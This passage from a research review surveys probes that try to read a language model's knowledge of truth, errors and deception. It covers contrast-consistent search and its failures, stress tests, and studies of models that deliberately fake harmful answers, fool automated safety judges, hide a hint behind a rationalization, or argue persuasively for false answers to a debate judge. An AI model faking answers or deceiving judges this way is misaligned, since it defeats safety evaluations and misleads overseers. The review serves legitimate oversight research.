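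The questions were also short. A sum contains one claim, which anyone can check with a calculator. Mallen and Belrose note that their models generally could not produce anything that people would find hard to evaluate. They suggest that a similar probe, trained on programs that people could check, might detect security flaws in code, but they did not try this.

They also tried to detect that something unusual was happening, without reading the answer itself. They collected the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new question's scores departed from the usual pattern. For the best probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. Johnston and colleagues later found that no such detector worked across all the models and tasks they tested, which suggests that this result was partly due to the setting.

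### Looking for truth without labels

All these probes needed labelled questions at some stage, which is a weakness if the hard cases differ from the easy ones in some way nobody has noticed. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that learns without labels. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

The method starts with contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Researchers run both texts through the model and save the hidden states. They then rescale the "Yes" states and the "No" states separately, so that each group has the same average and spread, because otherwise a probe could simply learn to recognize the last word. Finally they fit a linear probe by minimizing this loss, added up over all the questions:

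[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Here p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" text, and p⁻ is the probability it gives to the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second term is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the method needs a little outside help at the end to decide this.

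Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss does not single out truth. Suppose there are two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Are spiders insects?", and the text mentions that Alice would say yes to both, which is right for cats but wrong for spiders. The table gives the loss for four possible probes.

| What the probe follows | Cats: p⁺, p⁻ | Spiders: p⁺, p⁻ | Total loss |
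|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.005 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Nothing: it is always undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing: it accepts every text | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 3.425 |

A probe that tracks the truth has a loss of [0.95 − (1 − 0.05)]² + 0.05² = 0.0025 on each question. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion has the same loss, because she is equally consistent and never says both yes and no to one question. The loss rules out the undecided probe and the one that accepts everything, but it cannot distinguish a true opinion from a consistent false one.

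The feature does not have to be an opinion either. If we tossed a coin for each question and gave the "Yes" text 0.95 for heads and 0.05 for tails, and the "No" text the remainder, the loss would again be 0.005. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any way of sorting the questions into two groups can reach the lowest possible loss. They also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be transformed into one that has the same loss and sorts the questions in any chosen way.

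These proofs don't establish whether a linear probe can represent a given sorting or whether training would find it. In practice, training could still produce a probe that tracks the truth if truth were the most prominent feature in the hidden states, so the question requires experiments.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes had to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and CCS did well on the ordinary reviews. The researchers then added an irrelevant word, either "Banana" or "Shed", at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. They trained each probe 50 times from different random starting points, and in many of these runs CCS sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

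No real dataset would contain such a feature, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted a sentence giving Alice's view of each review, again chosen at random. CCS now predicted her view instead of the review's sentiment. It may not have found the model's representation of what Alice believes, though. They point out that the probe could be detecting something simpler, such as whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matched the one at the end.

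A third test removed that shortcut. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The probe then had to classify a new text on which she had given no opinion. In almost half of the runs, CCS gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but still did well on other topics. Two simpler label-free methods mostly gave the right answers, though the hidden states still split visibly in a way that could have misled them.

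A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the truth could be read from the hidden states, as it could in the quirky models. The label-free methods found whatever feature was most prominent. The logical consistency rule behind CCS also seems to have contributed little. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores consistency and just finds the direction in which the pairs of hidden states differ most, agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

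The results from the quirky models are slightly more favourable to CCS. Mallen and Belrose found that CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, so a CCS probe that did well on Alice's easy questions could usually be trusted on Bob's hard ones. But it did less well to begin with and closed only 54% of the gap. When they trained it on all the questions without labels, which is how it is meant to work, that fell to 15%. It was also sensitive to wording. With one model, mixing different wordings of the questions reduced the share of the gap it closed from 67% to about zero, while the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

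The results with Alice's opinion suggest that a label-free search through debate transcripts could easily find the judge's expected verdict instead of the truth. Training encourages a debater to represent what the judge will conclude, and that expected verdict is as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect cleverer consistency rules to have the same weakness, because a capable model can represent the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs will mostly satisfy the rules too.

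CCS would also find nothing wrong with the 1,024-step argument, because its loss compares only two statements at a time. Even if the probe read the author's beliefs exactly, the loss would be only about one in a million per step.

### Three stress tests

More recent work tested whether either approach, labels from easy cases or no labels at all, works in conditions closer to real use. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy in three ways: truth was the most prominent feature in the data, the training sets had equal numbers of true and false statements, and every question had a definite answer. They removed these advantages one at a time.

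They used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and compared several methods:

- asking the model directly, with or without examples that it had labelled itself
- label-free probes, including CCS and PCA
- an easy-to-hard probe, which learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then had to judge quite different material

For comparison they also trained probes on the true labels, which a real user would not have.

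**A feature more prominent than truth.** The researchers took school mathematics problems with two worked solutions, one right and one wrong, and tested whether the methods could identify the right one. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two solutions' answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When one solution had extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. A change of tense usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

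The methods failed more completely on political statements. Each statement was correct or incorrect and leaned left or right, and the two properties were unrelated. Even with a prompt about correctness, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning. The only exceptions were combinations of many PCA probes.

**An unbalanced training set.** If most of the available arguments are sound, a label-free method has few flawed ones to learn from. The researchers simulated this with lists of ten computer commands, some of which secretly did something malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training lists were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which does not use the training lists, reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

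The 0.87 is surprisingly good for a probe trained on comparisons of numbers, but it may overstate how well the probe detects malice. Because of how researchers produced the lists, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe lists and in none of the malicious ones. Part of the probe's score could come from detecting that difference rather than malice.

Imbalance did not always hurt. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA became much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, which surprised the researchers.

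**Questions with no definite answer.** The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to opinions. The researchers measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics solutions. The share is 50% if the method scores opinions the same way as solutions, and it approaches 100% if the opinions' scores cluster in the middle.

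Every method without access to the true labels scored below 60%, including some that distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8. A method that is quite accurate on questions with an answer can therefore be just as confident on questions without one. In an obfuscated argument, a probe could give confident scores to statements whose truth even the author cannot determine, and the judge might mistake those scores for knowledge.

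### Combining the methods

Canavan and colleagues had hoped to combine the two approaches, using unlabelled data from the hard task to find which features are present and labels from the easy task to identify which of them is truth. They tried training one probe on both by adding the CCS loss on the hard examples to the ordinary loss on the easy ones.

The researchers also tried collections of 128 or 256 probes, in case the right one was among them. The probes either had random weights or were taken from the main directions of variation that PCA finds. They then weighted each probe by how often it agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the easy labels.

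These combinations sometimes helped, as the PCA collections did with the political statements, but none was reliable across the tests. Other researchers had proposed a different way of rescaling the hidden states to deal with prominent features, but it made no noticeable difference to CCS or PCA when the professor's answer was present.

Some of these tests resemble arguments more than a quirky model's sums do, because a worked solution has several steps and the professor's answer is a fair stand-in for a judge's opinion. But school mathematics is easy to check, and the model under study was reading solutions that other models had written, so the probes measured its knowledge as a reader rather than as an author. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, or models that might deliberately interfere with the measurement.

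The researchers could detect the failures only because they had the true answers for the test set. Someone using the same methods on arguments no one can check would get equally confident scores and no sign that the probe had found political leaning, or a professor's answer, instead of truth.

### A result that uses the answer it is meant to find

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering the correct answer 84.7% of the time across three benchmarks, one of them based on quirky models, compared with 78.5% for CCS. But the study's design does not support the conclusion that the method finds out what a model knows.

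The method works on one question at a time, and its inputs include the correct answer, y*. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the model on the question with each possible answer attached, and looks for internal features that are more active with y* than with the others.
2. It picks the layer at which copying in the hidden state from the y* text does most to raise the probability that the model answers y*.
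3. It keeps the features that raise the probability of y* when their activity is increased, and combines them into one direction.
4. It adds that direction to the model's hidden state and checks whether the model now answers y*.

Success at the last step is unsurprising, because the earlier steps selected a direction that pushes the model towards y*. A useful control would supply a wrong answer as y* and measure how often the method "recovers" it. If the method recovered wrong answers nearly as often as correct ones, the 84.7% would measure how easily one can steer the model rather than the knowledge it contains. The comparison with CCS is also unfair, because CCS does not receive the answer to each question.

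The reported averages also don't match the listed results. The six results that Park and colleagues list for their method average 83.4%, not 84.7%, and those for CCS average 74.0%, not 78.5%. Correcting these averages would increase the method's advantage over CCS. The design is a bigger problem, because the method needs y* and so could not be used on an argument that nobody can check.

### Answers that are wrong on purpose

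In the experiments described so far, the falsehoods came from a trained habit or from someone else's mistakes. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) studies models that give wrong answers deliberately. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some models preferred to appear to help while giving instructions that would not work. The researchers gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking, and the preference for faking varied widely, even between models from the same company.

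They then told models to fake their answers and submitted the results to eight automated judges that safety researchers use to score harmful output. The judges rated many of the fakes as harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 and those from Moonshot's Kimi K2 averaged 0.95. More capable models generally produced more convincing fakes. The fakes also fooled the two judges designed to distinguish useful answers from ones that merely comply.

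To detect the fakes from the model's internals, Panfilov and colleagues used a linear probe of an existing design, trained on 306 pairs of texts. Both texts in each pair stated the same true fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but one began with an instruction to speak as an honest person and the other as a dishonest one. Because the fact was true in both texts, the probe could learn only how the hidden states differ when the model is instructed to be dishonest, not how to recognize false statements. To score a new answer, the researchers averaged the probe's output over every token of the model's written reasoning and final reply.

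The probe flagged more than 99% of the faked answers from three 32-billion-parameter models, and between 0.5% and 4.8% of their answers to ordinary requests. These figures are less informative than they look because the researchers had no record of which dangerous-sounding answers were actually wrong, and they used the probe partly to establish that the models were faking at all. A better test needs questions with known answers.

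### The test with known answers

The experiment used school mathematics problems in two versions, one with a harmless story and one with a criminal theme, both requiring the same form of arithmetic. Each model first answered the harmless versions. For the problems it solved, it then received the criminal version with an instruction to answer harmful questions deceptively. Sometimes the model ignored the instruction and gave the correct answer. If it gave a wrong answer, the error was probably deliberate, since it had just shown that it could do the calculation.

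The probe separated the deliberately wrong answers from the correct ones well in the larger models. The AUROC was 0.96 for QwQ-32B (85 answers of each kind), 0.94 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.89 for a 32-billion-parameter Nemotron model. In models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. Two of these models gave only four wrong answers each, so their figures are very uncertain. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same problems.

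Every prompt in this comparison contained the instruction to deceive, so the probe could not have separated the answers by detecting that instruction alone. Panfilov and colleagues also retrained QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful mathematics problems without being told to. It answered 82 problems wrongly and 39 correctly, and the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97.

They also tested whether the direction the probe found affects the model's behaviour. Adding it to QwQ-32B's hidden states, or subtracting it, moved the share of deliberately wrong answers up to 96% or down to 5%. The direction therefore has a causal effect on the answers, but this doesn't prove that it represents only deception, since the same change could also alter how the model interprets its instructions.

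### What the probe adds to the written reasoning

These results are also weaker evidence about hidden knowledge because GPT-5 did about as well as the probe when the researchers asked it to judge from the models' written reasoning whether they were being deceptive. On QwQ-32B, both had an F1 score of 96%, a measure that combines the share of deceptive answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Over eight models, the probe averaged 49% and GPT-5 averaged 47%, with both doing badly on the small ones.

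The models had mostly written down their plan to deceive, and the probe's score included those tokens. The probe needed far less computation than GPT-5, but the experiment does not show that it could detect a lie that the text does not reveal.

A failed trial supports the same conclusion. The researchers retrained Qwen3-32B as they had retrained QwQ-32B, but its answers stopped matching its reasoning. It would plan a deliberate error, sometimes work out the wrong result, and then give the correct answer. The probe flagged these correct answers as deceptive. It responded to the plan, or the text of the plan, rather than to whether the final answer was false. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that such probes depend on faithful written reasoning. That would be a serious limitation for models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

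### How close a planned error is to an unverifiable flaw

A deliberate error that a judge can't detect only partly resembles an undemonstrable flaw, because the model could have explained the error to the judge. The model often described it plainly in its reasoning. The judges were also other models giving quick scores, not people with time to investigate or an opponent to help them.

An unlocated flaw is less like these experiments, because the author plants no particular error. A probe for dishonest intent might still respond to the argument as a whole if the author represents itself as defending something false, but it would have nothing to detect if the author has only learned to write winning arguments.

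The probe might also make the opposite error and flag a debater as dishonest for defending an assigned position that is true, since the debater may not believe what it is arguing. Panfilov and colleagues did not test this, and the mathematics problems could not have revealed it because the dishonest answers were also the wrong ones. Separating dishonesty from incorrectness would require a model that argues insincerely for true conclusions as well as false ones.

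## Measurements on reasoning: whether hidden states show that a solution is wrong, and where

Several research groups have given language models mathematics and logic problems, saved the hidden states from each attempt, and tested whether a probe can tell failed attempts from successful ones. The errors are honest mistakes that the models were not told to make, unlike an argument built to mislead. But the solutions have many steps and the researchers have the right answers, so they can also test whether a probe finds the step where a solution fails.

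### Predicting that a solution is wrong

Reasoning models often try several approaches to a problem and reach a tentative answer with each. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six models wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new approach. Another model compared each tentative answer with the true one, and the researchers trained small classifiers to predict from the hidden states at the end of each approach whether its answer was right. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 on competition mathematics but only 0.67 on logic questions. The classifier trained on mathematics scored 0.63 on logic.

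Some of the signal was present before the model had written its answer. A tenth of the way through an approach, the classifier was right about 65% of the time, compared with 79% at the end. Stopping the model once the classifier gave a tentative answer a high probability of being correct reduced reasoning by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether hidden states reveal errors that a model does not admit. They trained a linear probe on the last-token hidden states of solutions to 100 competition problems and tested it on 200 others. With a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the probe's AUROC was 0.95. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones, and ranking solutions by it gave an AUROC of only 0.67. Solving each problem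 five times and checking whether the answers agreed gave 0.82. Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method, gave 0.72.

The result depends heavily on the model. On new problems, the AUROC was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 0.81 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.85 for a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The highest figure, 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter model, comes from repeatedly splitting the 100 training problems. The same procedure gave 0.92 for the smallest model, but its AUROC fell to 0.72 on new problems. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 33% of the training problems, while a 14-billion-parameter model solved 65%. Some of the 72-billion-parameter model's "errors" may therefore have been unfinished or badly formatted answers, which are easier to detect than faulty mathematics.

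### Wrong solutions or hard problems?

The probe might be detecting a signal that correlates with errors but doesn't reflect a belief that the solution is wrong. If it only detected that a problem was hard, it would still get a high AUROC, but it wouldn't help choose between two arguments about the same question.

Yuan and colleagues tested for this by having each model solve 50 problems five times and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The 3-billion-parameter model produced both right and wrong solutions to 18 problems. The probe gave the wrong solutions an average error score of 0.48 and the right ones 0.28, so it does detect something about the individual solution.

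But it detects much less than you would expect from the 0.95. Yuan and colleagues report the gap as 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.65 if the scores follow a bell curve. For the other three models in the main comparison, the same conversion gives values from 0.54 to 0.69. The reasoning model had 14 usable problems, and its wrong solutions scored slightly lower than its right ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

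In another experiment that supports this conclusion, the researchers generated 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. A probe that could rank solutions to the same problem well would have raised accuracy substantially, because about 90% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 12.

| How the answer was chosen from 12 solutions | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
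|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| Any right solution counts | 88% | 91% |

A debate judge has the same need, since both sides argue about the same question, which is equally difficult for both. The relevant measure is therefore the AUROC within a problem, which few studies report.

### Trying to correct the errors

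Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve the model's answers, including choosing among solutions, but none worked well. In one of the others, they subtracted the probe's direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. This raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and at the strongest setting it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.

In the third, they asked the model to revise its solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Revising only the wrong ones, which the researchers identified using the true answers, raised it by just 1 point. Being told that a solution was wrong barely helped the model repair it. A model that can tell a solution is wrong but not where the error is would behave this way, although it might also fail because the mathematics is too hard.

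The fourth method copied hidden states from a right solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Blending the two equally reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero, because the output stopped making sense. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how well the computation is going but does not steer it. The copying experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, since an intervention that destroys the output cannot show whether the original signal was steering the computation.

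Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result on 500 trivia questions in *Detection Without Correction*. They pushed the hidden states of seven models, with up to 7 billion parameters, along the probe's direction at six strengths, and no wrong answer became right. They also found that the probability a model gave to its own words predicted errors better than the probe did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the AUROC was 0.75 for the probability and 0.67 for the probe. The probe's advantage was that it could be used before the model had written any of its answer.

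A judge who only wants to withhold a reward doesn't need the solution to be corrected. But these failures make it harder to interpret the signal as a belief. If the model believed its solution was wrong and could act on that belief, we would expect some of these interventions to help.

### How much the text already reveals

A probe is useful only if it detects something that a reader of the text would miss. Yuan and colleagues trained a text classifier on the words in the first step of each solution. It reached an AUROC of 0.59, while a probe on the hidden state at the end of the same step reached 0.79. They take the gap of 0.20 as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. The text classifier should not be compared with the probe that reached 0.95, because that probe used complete solutions.

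The text looked much more informative in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each write 144,000 solutions to almost 36,000 hard mathematics problems. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier reached 0.78 and 0.77 using eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or changed course, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this one did not.

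The two studies disagree mainly because their text classifiers read different amounts of text. After one step, a model has written little that could indicate an error. By the end of a long solution it may have written a dozen expressions of doubt, and counting them predicts failure well. The models also differ, since those of Subhnil and colleagues write long reasoning with visible second thoughts, while most of Yuan and colleagues' write short solutions. The earlier text classifier was also trained on far fewer examples. Its 0.59 is therefore the result of one simple classifier, and a capable reader might have done better.

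*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines 412 answers in which the model had not stated a result in the first 48 tokens. Hidden states from those tokens predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given the question and the same tokens.

| How much of the solution | Hidden states | Text | Source |
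|---|---|---|---|
| The first step | 0.79 | 0.59 | Yuan and colleagues |
| The first 48 tokens | 0.76 | 0.64 | *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* |
| All of it | 0.81 | 0.77 | Subhnil and colleagues, larger model |

The models and tasks differ, so the table only suggests a trend, but it fits the explanation. Hidden states seem to signal errors earlier than the text does. By the end, the text contains most of the same information, but hidden states still add a little. When Subhnil and colleagues added the probe's score to the eleven text features, the AUROC rose by about 0.04.

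Sometimes the text of an answer predicts whether it is correct better than an internal probe does. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text.

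A model trained to persuade a judge would probably write arguments with few of these signs. The judge can also see hesitation and unfinished sentences, so training would remove them. The text classifiers would then lose much of their accuracy. The probes might keep theirs, or they might lose it too if they were only detecting the same hesitation in the hidden states.

### When the model only has to judge

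Villuri and colleagues also removed the free text. They gave a model the premises of an argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from valid ones by a single edit, such as a "not" or two swapped names. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered yes to all 1,200 questions, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Yet a linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.96 on kinds of argument it had not been trained on.

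Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was available without a probe. Before answering, a model gives a score to every possible next token. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered yes. Requiring a difference of about 2.9 before accepting a yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over this difference in scores shrank to about 0.01.

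The researchers then hid the premises to see whether the model was checking the logic or only noticing implausible sentences. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.82, which means that much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. For edits that swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, it fell from 0.92 to 0.59, so in those cases the probe depended on a comparison with the premises.

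A probe cannot recover a judgment that the model has not made. In another test, the model read four to six moves on a grid and had to say whether a stated final position was right, which it could not work out. The probe scored 0.58, barely better than guessing. With two or three moves, the probe scored 0.70.

### Finding the step where a solution fails

To test whether probes can locate an error, researchers need to decide which step caused the failure. Subhnil and colleagues stop a solution after each step, let the model continue from there several times, and measure how often it reaches the right answer. They define the failing step as the first one from which this success rate stays at or below 10% for the rest of the solution.

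Suppose a model writes six steps, and the researchers sample eight continuations after each:

| Step | What the model writes | Continuations that succeed | Best rate from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 5 of 8 | 75% |
| 1 | Sets up the right equation | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 2 | Tries an awkward substitution | 0 of 8 | 50% |
| 3 | Abandons the substitution | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 4 | Makes a sign error | 0 of 8 | 0% |
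| 5 | Solves the wrong equation | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| 6 | States the wrong answer | 0 of 8 | 0% |

The failing step is 4. Step 2 also had no successful continuations, but the model recovered from it.

This procedure sorts wrong solutions into three groups. For the larger model, about 53% were solutions where hardly any continuation succeeded from any point, including the start. Another 38% were single-step failures like the one in the table. The remaining 9% were near misses, which the model could still have got right from the last point tested.

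The probe that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 was poor at catching single-step failures. In the larger model, it gave 81% of them at least an even chance of being correct. It missed about the same share of the hopeless cases but only 47% of the near misses. Part of the reason is that only about 17% of all solutions were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe rarely puts the probability of an error above 50%. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors and raise more false alarms. But the cut-off does not explain why the probe rated single-step failures so much more likely to be correct than near misses. Perhaps errors are easier to detect when the model's answer is still unsettled than when the model has settled on a mistake. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, ranked the two groups the other way round, so the difference may reflect the probe's training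 more than the model.

The probe's estimate also hardly changed at the failing step itself. In the larger model, the predicted chance of success was only half a percentage point lower there than at other steps at a similar point in the same solution, and in the smaller model it was not detectably lower.

Subhnil and colleagues therefore trained probes to find the failing step, and compared them with a rule that uses no hidden states. Failing steps tend to come late, so the rule picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. If the fraction is three-quarters, for example, the rule picks step 15 in a solution with steps numbered 0 to 20. A guess counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing one.

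| Test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 2,289 new solutions | 46% | 47% |
| 4 billion parameters, 818 solutions labelled separately | 43% | 45% |
| 8 billion parameters, a different kind of probe | 43% | 50% |

No single probe beat the rule in any run, but averaging five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points under one training scheme. The hidden states may therefore hold a little information about where the error is, beyond what length provides.

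Measurement problems may partly explain the failure. In about half of the solutions, a processing mistake took the final step's reading from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because each tested step was labeled using between 4 and 16 continuations. The researchers suspect the label noise matters more. Other groups have used hidden states or maps of a model's internal computation to find the first step that is invalid in itself. That may be an easier target, because it doesn't depend on whether the model would later have recovered.

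Sampling continuations of a solution can find the failing step without a probe. A search that tested about seven points per solution came within two steps of the failing step 80% of the time, although it reused the samples that had defined the labels. Like the labels, the search needs the right answer to score each continuation, so it would not work on questions that people cannot check.

The definition would also fail for an argument built to mislead. If the author is aiming at a false conclusion, nearly every continuation will reach it, so the procedure would classify the argument as hopeless from the start without identifying a failing step.

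### Why detecting an error is easier than locating it

Many kinds of evidence can show that a solution is probably wrong without showing which step is wrong. For example, the problem may be hard, the reasoning may have gone on too long, or the answer may differ from the model's initial prediction.

To locate an error, a probe needs evidence tied to one place in the text. When a model makes an unintentional mistake, it probably did not detect a problem as it wrote the step, since otherwise it would have written something else. Its hidden states may therefore show no sign of the error until the consequences appear several steps later. This suggests that, for known but unverifiable flaws, a probe is more likely to detect whether the conclusion is wrong than to identify the step that failed.

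### Errors that experimenters insert

Probes detect mistakes far better when the experimenter inserts them. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four stages and replaced the model's answer to an early stage with a wrong one. If a problem needed 12 × 8 = 96, for example, the replacement might add the numbers and give 20. The other replacements were off by one, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, or used the wrong percentage. In all five models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe separated altered from unaltered working with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error the probe had not been trained on.

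The same probe could not predict whether the inserted error would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues treat this as their central finding, but the sample behind it seems small. Each standard model was tested in its unaltered form on 86 problems and solved fewer than a third of them. The inserted errors reduced accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, a net loss of three to seven problems, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers did not test whether a probe could identify which stage contained the error, and they list that as future work.

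Models can also recover from inserted errors without mentioning them. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, placed a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's reasoning. In one case, the reasoning carried the mistake through to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs recovered without mentioning the mistake on 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems, and corrected it explicitly less than 6% of the time. A small Qwen3 model corrected it explicitly 43% of the time and silently 20% of the time.

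Phan and colleagues tested whether the models had remembered the answers, or had ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. Silent recovery persisted on new problems, and also when they hid the question so that the models had only the corrupted reasoning. They then took the average difference between hidden states in recovered and ordinary answers and added it to the models' states. This made the models better at spotting mistakes, whereas Yuan and colleagues' attempts at steering had barely helped.

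Silent recovery was much rarer when the mistakes were the model's own. On the same benchmark without inserted errors, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of problems. The model still gave the right final answer on about one in nine of these, or 1.9% of all problems.

The two kinds of error fall on different problems, which probably explains much of the contrast. This model solves about 82% of the problems unaided, so most inserted errors are in problems it could have solved, while its own errors are in problems it could not. An inserted sum also conflicts with arithmetic the model does well, whereas a mistake the model writes itself fits what it was already likely to write.

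High scores on inserted errors are therefore most relevant when the author knows exactly which step is false, as with an undemonstrable flaw. Even then their relevance is limited, because anyone can check a sum like 3 + 4, while an undemonstrable flaw may depend on knowledge that the model represents less clearly. The scores are less relevant still to an obfuscated argument, because its author cannot determine whether the steps it chose are true.

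### Arguments for a conclusion the model knows is false

The closest experiment on arguments is in *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had six models write persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly in subjects such as philosophy, law and marketing. They then used a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of each argument to classify whether the answer it defended was right or wrong. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for those with 7 and 14 billion, and more than 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

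The experiment does not show whether the models knew that their arguments were false. The prompts explicitly asked for these arguments, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this strongly influenced the results. They also doubt that the models are consistent enough to have intentions. In the larger models, the researchers could remove one direction after another and still train a working probe, in some cases for nearly a hundred rounds. Arguments for wrong answers may therefore differ from the others in many ways, some of which could have little to do with deception. The study did not try to locate the false step in an argument.

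Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied reasoning towards a conclusion fixed in advance. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A, and looked at cases in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The task was to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. A probe on the hidden states after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the text. A probe on the hidden states before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5 nano.

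So hidden states can show that the conclusion came before the argument. But a probe for this, like the probe for dishonest intent, could flag an honest debater who was assigned a true conclusion. A model that follows a hint may also believe the hint, and the hint may be right.

No known study probes a model while it writes a proof it knows to be false. In a related experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, models gave deliberately wrong sums, but they had mostly written down their plan to deceive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) produced 30 false arguments that would suit such a study. A model was given the correct answer to a graduate-level science question and told to defend a wrong one to a second model, which acted as judge. It persuaded the judge in 12 of 198 attempts, and in 18 of 198 when the prompt also said that the judge was a smaller model.

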